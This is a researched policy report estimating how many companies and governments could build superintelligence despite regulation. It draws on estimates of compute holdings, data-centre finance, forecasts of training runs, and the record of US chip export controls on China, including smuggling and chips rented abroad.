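# How many actors could build frontier superintelligence despite safety regulation

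## What the question asks and what it would take to build superintelligence

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that clearly outperforms the best human experts in nearly every intellectual field, including AI research. As of December 2026, it does not exist, as far as anyone outside the leading laboratories can tell. It would be more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe as AI that would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. They think superintelligence may follow soon after AGI, and may eventually be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice.

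The number of companies and governments able to build superintelligence matters because a ban may fail if even one of them breaks it. A speed limit, by contrast, still makes a road safer when one driver in ten ignores it. Rendall and colleagues cite writers who argue that building superintelligence first could let a state or a private group take over the world, and they also warn that people could lose control of the technology. One builder would be enough for either outcome. If each of ten builders is 95% likely to obey a ban, independently of the others, the chance that all ten obey is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. With two builders, it is about 90%.

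An imperfectly enforced rule can still delay superintelligence, which is some people's main goal. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040 through a verified slowdown between the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look*. The group wants several companies in several countries to advance slowly and in the open. Since this plan allows for many builders, the concern is how many actors could exceed the agreed pace.

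An actor here is a company, government or other body that can decide on its own to start a large AI project and carry it through. Google DeepMind and its parent Google count as one actor, since Google controls the money and the machines. OpenAI and Anthropic are harder to classify because they own very little of the hardware they use, and a cloud provider could stop a project by refusing to serve them.

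Safety regulation covers laws, licences and international agreements that forbid building superintelligence or allow it only on conditions. Much of what people now propose is milder. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "pace" automated AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, examined that request in a 2026 report and recommended transparency laws first, then thresholds. If some kind of automated AI research crossed a threshold that signals severe risk, the government would encourage companies to move chips and staff to safer work. A transparency law does not forbid building superintelligence, so the number of actors who could build it despite regulation depends heavily on which regulation is meant.

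### Chips, operations and weights

Building a modern AI model takes computing power, or compute, which in practice means specialised chips in data centres. Developers use it in three ways. Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model, called parameters or weights, until the model performs well. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions or do work. Research experiments are trial runs that show which methods are worth trying at full scale.

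Experiments are a large part of the cost of developing an AI model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' spending on research compute with the cost of the final runs behind their released models. Final runs took 9.6% at OpenAI, which spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. They took 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies whose stock-market filings supplied the data. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the arithmetic performed than of the spending, because they tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do. Even so, an actor that could pay for only one final run would be a long way from being able to do new research.

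Inference takes a large part of the rest. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and development and half to serve its users. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on development compute and $2.7 billion on inference that year. A government project with no customers could in principle use nearly all its chips for development, which is one reason comparing total chip stocks can mislead.

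The size of a training run is a number of FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. In mid-2026 Epoch AI listed the largest known run as that of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so undisclosed runs have probably passed that mark. To turn the figure into chips and dollars, one can use the formula that Denain and Wu apply:

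chip-hours = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600)

An H100, the Nvidia chip the industry uses as a standard of comparison, can perform about 9.89×10¹⁴ operations a second at the numerical precision common in training. At 30% of that peak, a run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP takes about 470 million chip-hours. A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish in roughly six and a half months, and at $2 per chip-hour the run would cost about $940 million. The real cost would be higher because the later stages of training, in which the model learns by trial and error, use chips less efficiently.

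Chips differ, so analysts convert them to H100-equivalents, or H100e. Epoch AI (2026) bases the conversion on each chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that a laboratory with one million H100e could do dozens of training runs at once on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. The figure in the title of Lee's *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (2025) is the number of runs a single site could do each month. The unit is crude because two fleets with the same H100e total may train a model at different speeds. Nvidia's H800, for example, matches the H100 in peak speed but has worse memory and slower links between chips.

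All this produces a file of weights. Most leading US companies keep the file private and let customers send requests to the model. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall the copies. In a review of 2025, Epoch AI noted that billions of people have access to open models small enough to run on a personal computer, and that frontier abilities are likely to become widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

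### Counting with three filters

An actor belongs in the count if it has the inputs, wants to proceed and faces nothing that stops it. The inputs are compute, models, data and skilled staff, including any the actor could soon get. Actors that nothing stops include companies outside the rule's territory, companies that hide their work, and governments that ignore the rule.

In a hypothetical case, ten actors have the inputs to build superintelligence, six of them want to build it, and regulation cannot stop four of those six. The answer is then four. Counting every actor with enough chips and staff would give ten, and counting only those that also want to build it would give six. If a treaty then brought two of the four under effective inspection, the answer would drop to two, although no actor's capability or ambition had changed.

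Knowing how many actors pass each filter is not enough to work out how many pass all of them. Suppose an analyst knows only that six of the ten are willing and that four of the ten are beyond the rule's reach. Multiplying the percentages gives 10 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 2.4, but the true number could be anywhere from zero, if the four out of reach are all content to wait, to four, if they are all eager.

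There are reasons to expect the higher end. A company determined to go ahead has more reason than a cautious one to move abroad, conceal its work or lobby for an exemption instead of complying. A government that wants its own project can exempt it from the law. Willingness also leads to capability, because ambitious actors are the ones who raise the money and order the chips.

The influence also runs the other way. An actor has less reason to hold back if it believes regulation can't reach a rival, and Rendall and colleagues quote the Trump administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" in its race with China. A rule that visibly bound everyone might reduce the number of willing actors, even without prosecutions. IFP raises a related concern when it asks that near-term policies avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries. A rule that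 slowed only cautious actors would give the lead to less cautious ones without reducing the number that could build superintelligence despite regulation.

### Arriving first, following and obtaining

An actor with the inputs to build superintelligence eventually may still be unable to build it first. The first to build it has to pay for the search, including its dead ends, as well as the final training run. A follower reaches the same capability months or years later and may pay much less, because it already knows that the capability is possible and often has a fair idea of how to achieve it. According to Denain and Wu, followers can learn from publications and rumours, train on a leading model's output, and study how that model behaves. If this saved much money, followers should spend a larger share of their research compute on final training runs than leaders do. MiniMax's share of 22.6%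 fits that prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3% does not. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, and it covers only three companies.

Some actors would download, buy or steal a finished system instead of building one, and would need only enough chips to run it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that if developers built very powerful AI and then delayed its release for safety, there was a good chance that the systems, or the techniques behind them, would leak or be stolen (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). A thief who stole the weights would have a working system at once, while one who stole only the techniques could catch up faster but would still need the compute to train a system.

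In the invented case, perhaps only two of the four unstopped actors could build superintelligence first, while the other two depend on copying. A rule that stopped the two leaders would still leave two actors in the count, but it might delay superintelligence by years. If a leader succeeded and its weights were stolen or leaked, dozens of organisations that never passed the capability filter could be running superintelligence within weeks. These organisations would not count as builders, and a limit on training runs would not affect them. But any of them with enough chips could soon start building, because a superintelligent system is by definition better than people at AI research.

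### How much would it take?

Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence needs, or whether it needs new ideas. This is the largest uncertainty in the count, and well-informed people disagreed about it sharply in late 2026.

In the interview of November 16, 2026, Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. Eleven days later, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was much more doubtful in a conversation with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). They disagreed mainly about whether software progress alone could produce superintelligence. In this scenario, AI systems take over AI research and find better methods for a fixed stock of chips. Those methods produce better AI researchers, and the cycle continues through many orders of magnitude of improvement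 before it slows to a stop. Erdil thought this was 10 to 20% likely over the next three years, and Kokotajlo thought it was more than 50% likely. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

The main objection to the software route is that AI researchers may have plenty of ideas but too few chips to test them. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats this as the best argument against a software-driven takeoff. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) raises one version of the objection, which is that some breakthroughs pay off only at large scale, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. An automated laboratory with a small budget could test such an idea, see no benefit and discard it.

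Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, argued in Seoul on October 12 that ever-larger language models will not deliver the next AI breakthrough (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world*). He expects it to come from "world models", which predict how the physical world changes in response to an action. His evidence is that AI can prove theorems while robots still fail at chores a ten-year-old can do untrained. He also runs AMI Labs, a company that is developing world models. His argument has less force against superintelligence as defined here, which requires mastery of intellectual fields and not of housework, though a poor grasp of cause and effect would be a handicap in any experimental science.

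These opinions change. On November 13, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel had thought this was at least most of a decade away.

The number of actors who could build superintelligence depends heavily on how much compute it would take. Epoch AI's median estimates for five large US developers at the end of 2025 range from about 615,000 to 1.74 million H100e. If superintelligence took half a million H100e and the right software, all five would already have had enough chips. Others might have too, since Epoch AI estimates that those five together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. If it took ten million, none of the five would have had enough, and the only candidates would be those able to pay for the next generation or two of data centres.

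The rule would also be easier to enforce if superintelligence required a lot of computing power, because very large data centres are hard to hide and the chips come from few suppliers. If it required little, more actors could build it and enforcement would be weaker. If building it requires a new idea, as LeCun believes, the number of chips an actor has is a poor guide to whether it will be first. The number of capable actors might stay at one while a single laboratory kept the idea secret, then jump to include everyone with enough chips to use it once others learned it.

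## Who has enough computing power

The five AI developers with the most compute are probably all American. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much compute each was using at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference combined. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of SpaceX, and Meta Superintelligence Labs is the division that builds Meta's most advanced models.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Main evidence |
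|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 | Google's chip stock and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 | A leaked OpenAI memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 | Meta's chip stock and a guess at the division's share |
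| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 | Its known data centres |

The OpenAI figure has the best support. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts (GW) of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this power into chips by assuming that OpenAI's mix of chips followed Nvidia's sales, and dividing the power by what each type draws in a server. As a check, it also makes an estimate from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025, and gets 1.64 million H100e. The main estimate probably leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models to its own customers, which could add as much as a quarter.

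Epoch AI had to rely on a competitor's figure for Anthropic. OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW of power capacity, and Epoch AI multiplied this by about 865 H100e per megawatt, a blended figure for the different chips Anthropic uses. Reported spending doesn't fit this estimate very well, since Anthropic's cloud bill in 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, while its power capacity was supposedly about three-quarters of OpenAI's. This may be because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips.

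Google does not publish how it divides its chips. The DeepMind estimate assumes that 69% of the roughly 5 million H100e that Google owned were running and that DeepMind had 46% of those, though its share could be anywhere from 32% to 67%. OpenAI's narrow lead over Google DeepMind may therefore not be real. Meta also uses its chips to choose posts and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and the researchers call their guess at the split "vibe-sy".

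The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts worldwide sales by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100e. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of those were in operation, and the five used about 38% of working AI compute. If it takes six months, about 12 million were in operation, and the five's share was closer to half. Much of the rest probably ran smaller developers' models, open-weight models and recommendation systems.

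These estimates are now a year old, and for 2026 there is more evidence about spending than about chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with a cloud bill of $6.8 billion for all of 2025. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as the year before. In some outside forecasts, OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026, which for OpenAI would mean around 7 million H100e. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 site in Memphis had about 1.5 million H100e by November, nearly as many as OpenAI was using in total a year earlier.

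### Renting and owning

The US companies known as hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google has about a quarter of the world's compute. Microsoft has the equivalent of just under 3.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, Amazon roughly 2.5 million, Meta about 2.3 million and Oracle just over 1 million. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips. Chinese companies together own a little over 5% of the total, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rent abroad.

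This gives the owners a veto over two of the leading developers. In 2025 Anthropic depended mainly on Amazon and Google, and OpenAI on Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips. But the veto is getting weaker because both developers have found more suppliers. In 2026 OpenAI signed with Amazon, while Anthropic added CoreWeave and agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. The xAI deal suggests that a developer can rent a competitor's data centre within months if it pays enough.

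The chip owners are also possible builders. They use their chips for cloud rental, their own AI laboratories, and products such as search and advertising, and they could move chips between these uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Microsoft and Amazon have divisions working on large models, though these appear to be much less advanced than Google's and Meta's. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, so Google could in principle give DeepMind far more compute than it has now.

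The same chips cannot support two projects at once. If Amazon reassigned the chips at its New Carlisle site in Indiana to its own laboratory, Anthropic would lose them. Counting both the owners and the renters of chips shows who might run a frontier project, but it overstates how many could do so at the same time.

### A run of 10²⁷ FLOP

How many chips are enough? Consider a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the size of the largest known one, that has to finish in 100 days. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a developer might achieve 40% of that. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so:

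chips needed = 10²⁷ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 290,000

The number of chips needed depends heavily on the share of their peak speed that the run achieves. Epoch AI's historical data show a range of 20% to 60%. The run would need about 580,000 chips at 20% and about 190,000 at 60%. Taking 200 days instead of 100 would halve these numbers.

All five developers had more than 290,000 H100e at the end of 2025, even at the low end of their estimated ranges. Among chip owners, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle and SpaceXAI also exceeded that amount. The 16 million H100e then in operation could have supported about 55 runs of this size at once if their owners had used them for nothing else.

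It is easier to train a model on chips that sit together, so single sites matter too. In early June 2026, seven of the sites that Epoch AI tracks had more than 290,000 H100e:

| Site | H100e | Owner | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | 760,000 | Meta | Meta |
| New Carlisle | 690,000 | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Colossus 2 | 560,000 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene | 510,000 | Oracle | OpenAI |
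| Fairwater Wisconsin | 450,000 | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Pryor | 310,000 | Google | Google DeepMind |

Each of the five developers could therefore have done the run at a single site. Colossus 1, with about 280,000, would have needed a few extra days. The only Alibaba site on the list, with 130,000, would have needed more than seven months.

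Experiments require much more compute on top of the final run's 29 million chip-days. If the final run took 9.6% of research compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, a developer would need about 830,000 H100s running research all year, plus any chips it used to serve customers. If the share were 22.6%, as at MiniMax, it would need about 350,000 for research.

Only OpenAI and Google DeepMind seem to have had enough computing power to meet the higher figure at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had about 900,000 H100e for research and development and DeepMind had about a million, though the evidence for DeepMind is weak. SpaceXAI's entire fleet was too small, and Anthropic's research share probably was too. Meta would have had to use more than four-fifths of its laboratory's computing power. After another year of building, most or all of the five would probably have enough computing power for the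 whole programme.

### The price of a frontier project

At $2 per chip-hour, the final run of 10²⁷ FLOP would cost about $1.4 billion. The year of research around it, including the final run but not salaries or data, would cost about $14 billion at OpenAI's ratio, or $6 billion at MiniMax's. Buying 290,000 H100s instead, at $24,000 to $48,000 each with servers and networking, would cost between $7 billion and $14 billion, not including a building and electricity.

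Newer and larger sites cost more. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. New Carlisle, at about 1.1 GW, cost about $35 billion, or roughly $50,000 per H100e. Quartz (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI plans to spend around $600 billion on chips and data centres by the end of the decade. The hyperscalers together expected to spend nearly $700 billion in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), though this includes maintenance and capacity for later years.

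Anthropic's expansion shows how a company can get this much compute without having the cash. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced $50 billion of investment in US infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces where the money came from. Anthropic promised to lease more than 1 GW of TPUs, Google's AI chips, for five years. A company set up for this one deal then arranged to borrow $34.5 billion from investors, buy the machines as they arrived and lease them to Anthropic, whose payments would repay the loans. Other companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build five data centres with a capacity of 1.43 GW.

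Suppliers made these loans much easier to get. Broadcom, which helps Google produce TPUs, agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Google similarly backed the data-centre rents. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of the debt Broadcom backed and wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion it did not, though that part would also be repaid last.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. This seems right for Anthropic, whose annualised revenue passed $47 billion by May 2026, but is less certain for newcomers. A company with no customers would probably have to pay more to borrow, and might not find a company like Broadcom or Google willing to guarantee its debts. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone next plan to support more than 20 GW by the end of 2028, and CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*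 names OpenAI and Anthropic as the beneficiaries.

### Where the chips come from

A newcomer with money still needs chips and electricity. At most steps of chip production only a few firms matter.

The first step in making AI chips is designing them. Nvidia accounted for 65.5% of the AI compute that the main designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*. Google shipped about a third as much as Nvidia, and AMD, Amazon and China's Huawei shipped much less. Designing an advanced chip takes a year or longer, and Nvidia and AMD each have tens of thousands of employees, according to *How AI Chips Are Made* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Even Google and Amazon use outside design partners. OpenAI also uses one, Broadcom, which began shipping OpenAI's first chip in 2026.

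The designer sends its files to a factory, which builds the circuits on thin discs of silicon called wafers. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, a single company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost all AI chips. TSMC produces for both Nvidia and its competitors, so a buyer who switches from Nvidia to Google still depends on the same factories.

Each AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside it in the same package and feeds it data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of this memory. Epoch AI estimates that memory has risen from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63%.

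The factories in turn depend on specialised machines. IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China* singles out photolithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on the wafer. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the most advanced type. A country that wanted to make frontier chips without foreign help would need its own substitutes for both TSMC and ASML.

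Many companies can provide a site with electricity, but a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. Land is of little use without a large grid connection and permits. Anthropic's partner Fluidstack worked with several developers at once so that it could build at five sites in parallel.

### How many could start by 2028

Outside China, five companies run frontier projects on this scale today: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle own enough chips to start one, bringing the total to eight.

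It is harder to count the actors who could buy enough computing power within two years. A gigawatt site begun in December 2026 would not be finished until about January 2029, so a newcomer would have to take over chips and buildings that others had already ordered. The list of sites under construction gives a rough guide. According to Epoch AI's June 2026 projections, six more companies will own or have developed a site with at least 290,000 H100e by January 2028, which would bring the total to fourteen. The six are CoreWeave, DayOne, Fluidstack, Nscale, QTS and G42, an Abu Dhabi company whose site could reach 2 million H100e.

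Fourteen could easily be too high, because four of the six already have tenants for these sites, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and a company that rents out buildings doesn't usually have a team that can train a frontier model. It could also be too low, because the list covers only a minority of the world's AI compute. In addition, 290,000 H100e was less than 2% of the stock in operation at the end of 2025, so a rich company or government might be able to rent that many from several cloud providers, if the providers agreed.

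### A forecast of 200 models

Some forecasts suggest a far larger field. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that the number of notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would rise from about 10 at the start of 2026 to 30 a year later and 235 by 2030. Notable models are those that set records, cost a lot, attract many users or citations, or are historically important.

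The researchers projected the size of the largest training run from spending, hardware prices and the length of runs. They assumed that the sizes of other models relative to the largest would follow roughly the pattern seen since 2010. They then projected how many notable models would appear each year and counted those above the threshold. They varied the most important assumptions across three scenarios.

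| Scenario | Largest cluster in 2030 | Notable models released in 2030 | Models near the largest run in 2030 | Total above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 68 | 3 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 162 | 11 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 310 | 56 | 528 |

A model is "near" the largest run if it used more than a tenth as much compute. The researchers first estimated that the median cluster would cost about $300 billion, then lowered the estimate when they saw how much electricity all the training would need. They also tested the method by forecasting the number of new models in 2024 at four compute levels. Using data up to 2019, it was off by 8.5 on average. Using data up to 2022, it was off by five, which is still large compared with a forecast of ten.

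Since May 2025, spending has looked closer to the forecast's median scenario than to its conservative one. The conservative scenario has investment levelling off at $30 billion in hardware for a single cluster. New Carlisle had cost about $35 billion by mid-2026, including buildings, and Colossus 2 now has about twice New Carlisle's computing capacity. The growth of training runs is harder to check. In the median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6 times a year, which would have taken it from Grok 4's 5×10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025 to over 2×10²⁷ a year later. Yet in mid-2026 Grok 4 was still the largest run that Epoch AI knew of. Secrecy may explain this, because there is little information about the training of closed models after early 2025. This also makes it hard to tell whether the count is really close to 30.

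Even if the forecast is right, there would be fewer than 235 actors, because one developer can release several models. The median path adds about 205 models between the start of 2027 and 2030. If each developer released three a year, 23 developers would account for all of them, and at six a year, 11 or 12 would. The threshold is also fixed at 10²⁶ FLOP, which an average notable model would reach by 2030, so a developer could cross it while remaining far from the frontier. The 11 models near the largest run are a better guide to the number of actors, though some of those would share a developer. But a count of published models leaves out secret projects, as well as companies that have the chips but have not yet used them for a large run.

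### Is compute concentrating?

Ownership of AI compute has become more concentrated. Epoch AI found that the five hyperscalers' share of the world total rose from 63% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, although its data do not cover every owner.

Use may be concentrating faster. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year and the world's threefold. If the pair began at 20% and kept growing at those rates, their share after n years would be:

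share = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)ⁿ

This calculation gives 40% after about two and a half years and over 80% after five. Epoch AI calls it naive, and its two growth rates are based on only a few years of data.

Later figures mostly support it. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, while the computing power of newly sold chips was growing 2.5-fold. Spending is an imperfect measure, since rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. But SpaceX, the smallest of the five, also rented chips to two larger competitors, Anthropic and Google.

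Once the leaders use most of the world's chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the chip industry does. To keep quadrupling it each year, they would need total investment, already approaching $1 trillion, to more than double annually. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

Greater concentration of compute would not necessarily reduce the number of capable actors. An actor with a steady 1% of the world's working AI compute had about 160,000 H100e at the end of 2025. If the total triples each year, that actor will have 1.44 million H100e at the end of 2027, more than Anthropic probably had at the end of 2025. If superintelligence takes a fixed amount of compute, more actors will have enough every year, even while the leaders pull further ahead. But if only the largest fleets can provide enough at any given time, the number could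 fall to two or three.

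## China and other states under chip export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China to protect its military and commercial lead. The rules do not mention superintelligence, but they are the most determined and sustained attempt to limit which countries can build frontier AI. Their record is the best evidence on how a safety rule enforced through chips might fare against a government that rejects it.

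### What the controls cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules and decides on licences, and the Justice Department prosecutes violations. The controls apply to AI chips above certain performance limits, to high-bandwidth memory, and to the machines that make advanced chips. They can also apply to goods made abroad, so a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan with American technology may need an American licence.

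Nvidia at first designed chips for China that complied with the limits. The 2022 rule covered chips based on both their arithmetic speed and the speed of their links to other chips, so Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower links. Chinese customers bought about 240,000 of them before BIS tightened the rule in October 2023. Nvidia's next model for China, the H20, had about 15% of the arithmetic speed of its H200 but very fast memory, which suits inference. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025, when the US government began to require licences for it too. The US government reversed course in July, and China then restricted H20 imports.

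BIS loosened the controls further on January 15, 2026. It stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips like the H200 and began to judge applications case by case, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An H200 matches the H100 in peak speed and has more memory, so it counts as about one H100e. Applicants had to show that the sale would not reduce supply to American customers, that the Chinese buyer had compliance and screening procedures, and that the chips had been independently tested in the United States.

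By May, BIS had approved the sale to China of more than 879,000 of the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips that companies had applied to sell. These figures come from records that a House committee released in November, summarised in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). According to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

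Few of these chips reached mainland China. Kessler told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August, and most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). By November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, and the Chinese government, reluctant to rely more on American technology, would not approve large-scale imports (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Reuters reported that several Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 (cited in Crawford, *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, 2026).

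### Foreign subsidiaries

In November 2023, BIS began to require a licence for advanced chips going to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company was located. In January 2025, the Biden administration moved much of this requirement into the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences worldwide. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Exporters then asked whether the older requirement still applied to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

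On May 31, 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that its licensing requirements for advanced chips cover Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A spokesperson told the press that the guidance clarified requirements in force since 2023, according to Tolomia (2026). Tom's Hardware reported a claim that these subsidiaries had meanwhile obtained hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. The guidance lets legitimate data-centre operators keep using chips they already have "until further notice", so it mainly affects future purchases.

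The requirement also applies only to destinations outside the United States. In November 2026, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* identified at least two Nvidia customers in California with Chinese owners. Even a strict BIS rule can depend on sellers to find out who their customers are. Also in November 2026, fifteen security and AI policy experts asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Nvidia had kept selling to customers after seeing evidence that they were diverting chips to China, according to ChinaTechNews' *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026).

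### Where Chinese developers get compute

ChinaTalk estimated China's compute at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, counting chips in the country and those Chinese companies rent abroad. The estimate predates the H200 deliveries.

| Source | Median estimate (H100e) | Range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Chinese companies' own chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
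| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Rented data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

A second analyst at ChinaTalk estimated the total from what China's models would need for training and inference, and got nearly the same result. The two analysts compared notes only after they had finished. A reader of the first article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, close to the 1.8 million total for the first three rows of the table. ChinaTalk still claims accuracy only to within a factor of ten.

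The row for Chinese companies' own chips includes many with foreign-made processor dies. Huawei designs the Ascend chips that make up over three-quarters of it, but *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that TSMC made more than 2 million Ascend dies for Huawei's front companies after the controls had begun. The 1.25 million Ascends in ChinaTalk's count would need about 1.9 million dies, so TSMC could have supplied most of them, even allowing for some losses in assembly. That supply has since stopped, so past Ascend production is a poor guide to what China can make alone.

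Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher estimate of smuggling, with a median of 660,000 H100e through 2025 and a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It averages two calculations, one based on allegations that chips left legal channels (median 530,000) and one based on the number and size of sellers inside China (700,000). Public allegations alone add up to nearly 300,000. The main unknown is how much smuggling has gone unnoticed, and the estimate allows for a detection rate from 10% to 80%. Customs records support a large number. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips (*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*).

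Renting is the largest source and is generally legal, subject to sanctions lists and limits on how customers use the chips. Much of the capacity is in Southeast Asia, where ByteDance uses a large Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk doubts that rented chips are useful for large training runs because sending data to and from China causes delays, but the delays matter little when a whole run fits inside one foreign site, because the chips then communicate mainly with each other. The US government could still cut off access by regulating the cloud companies.

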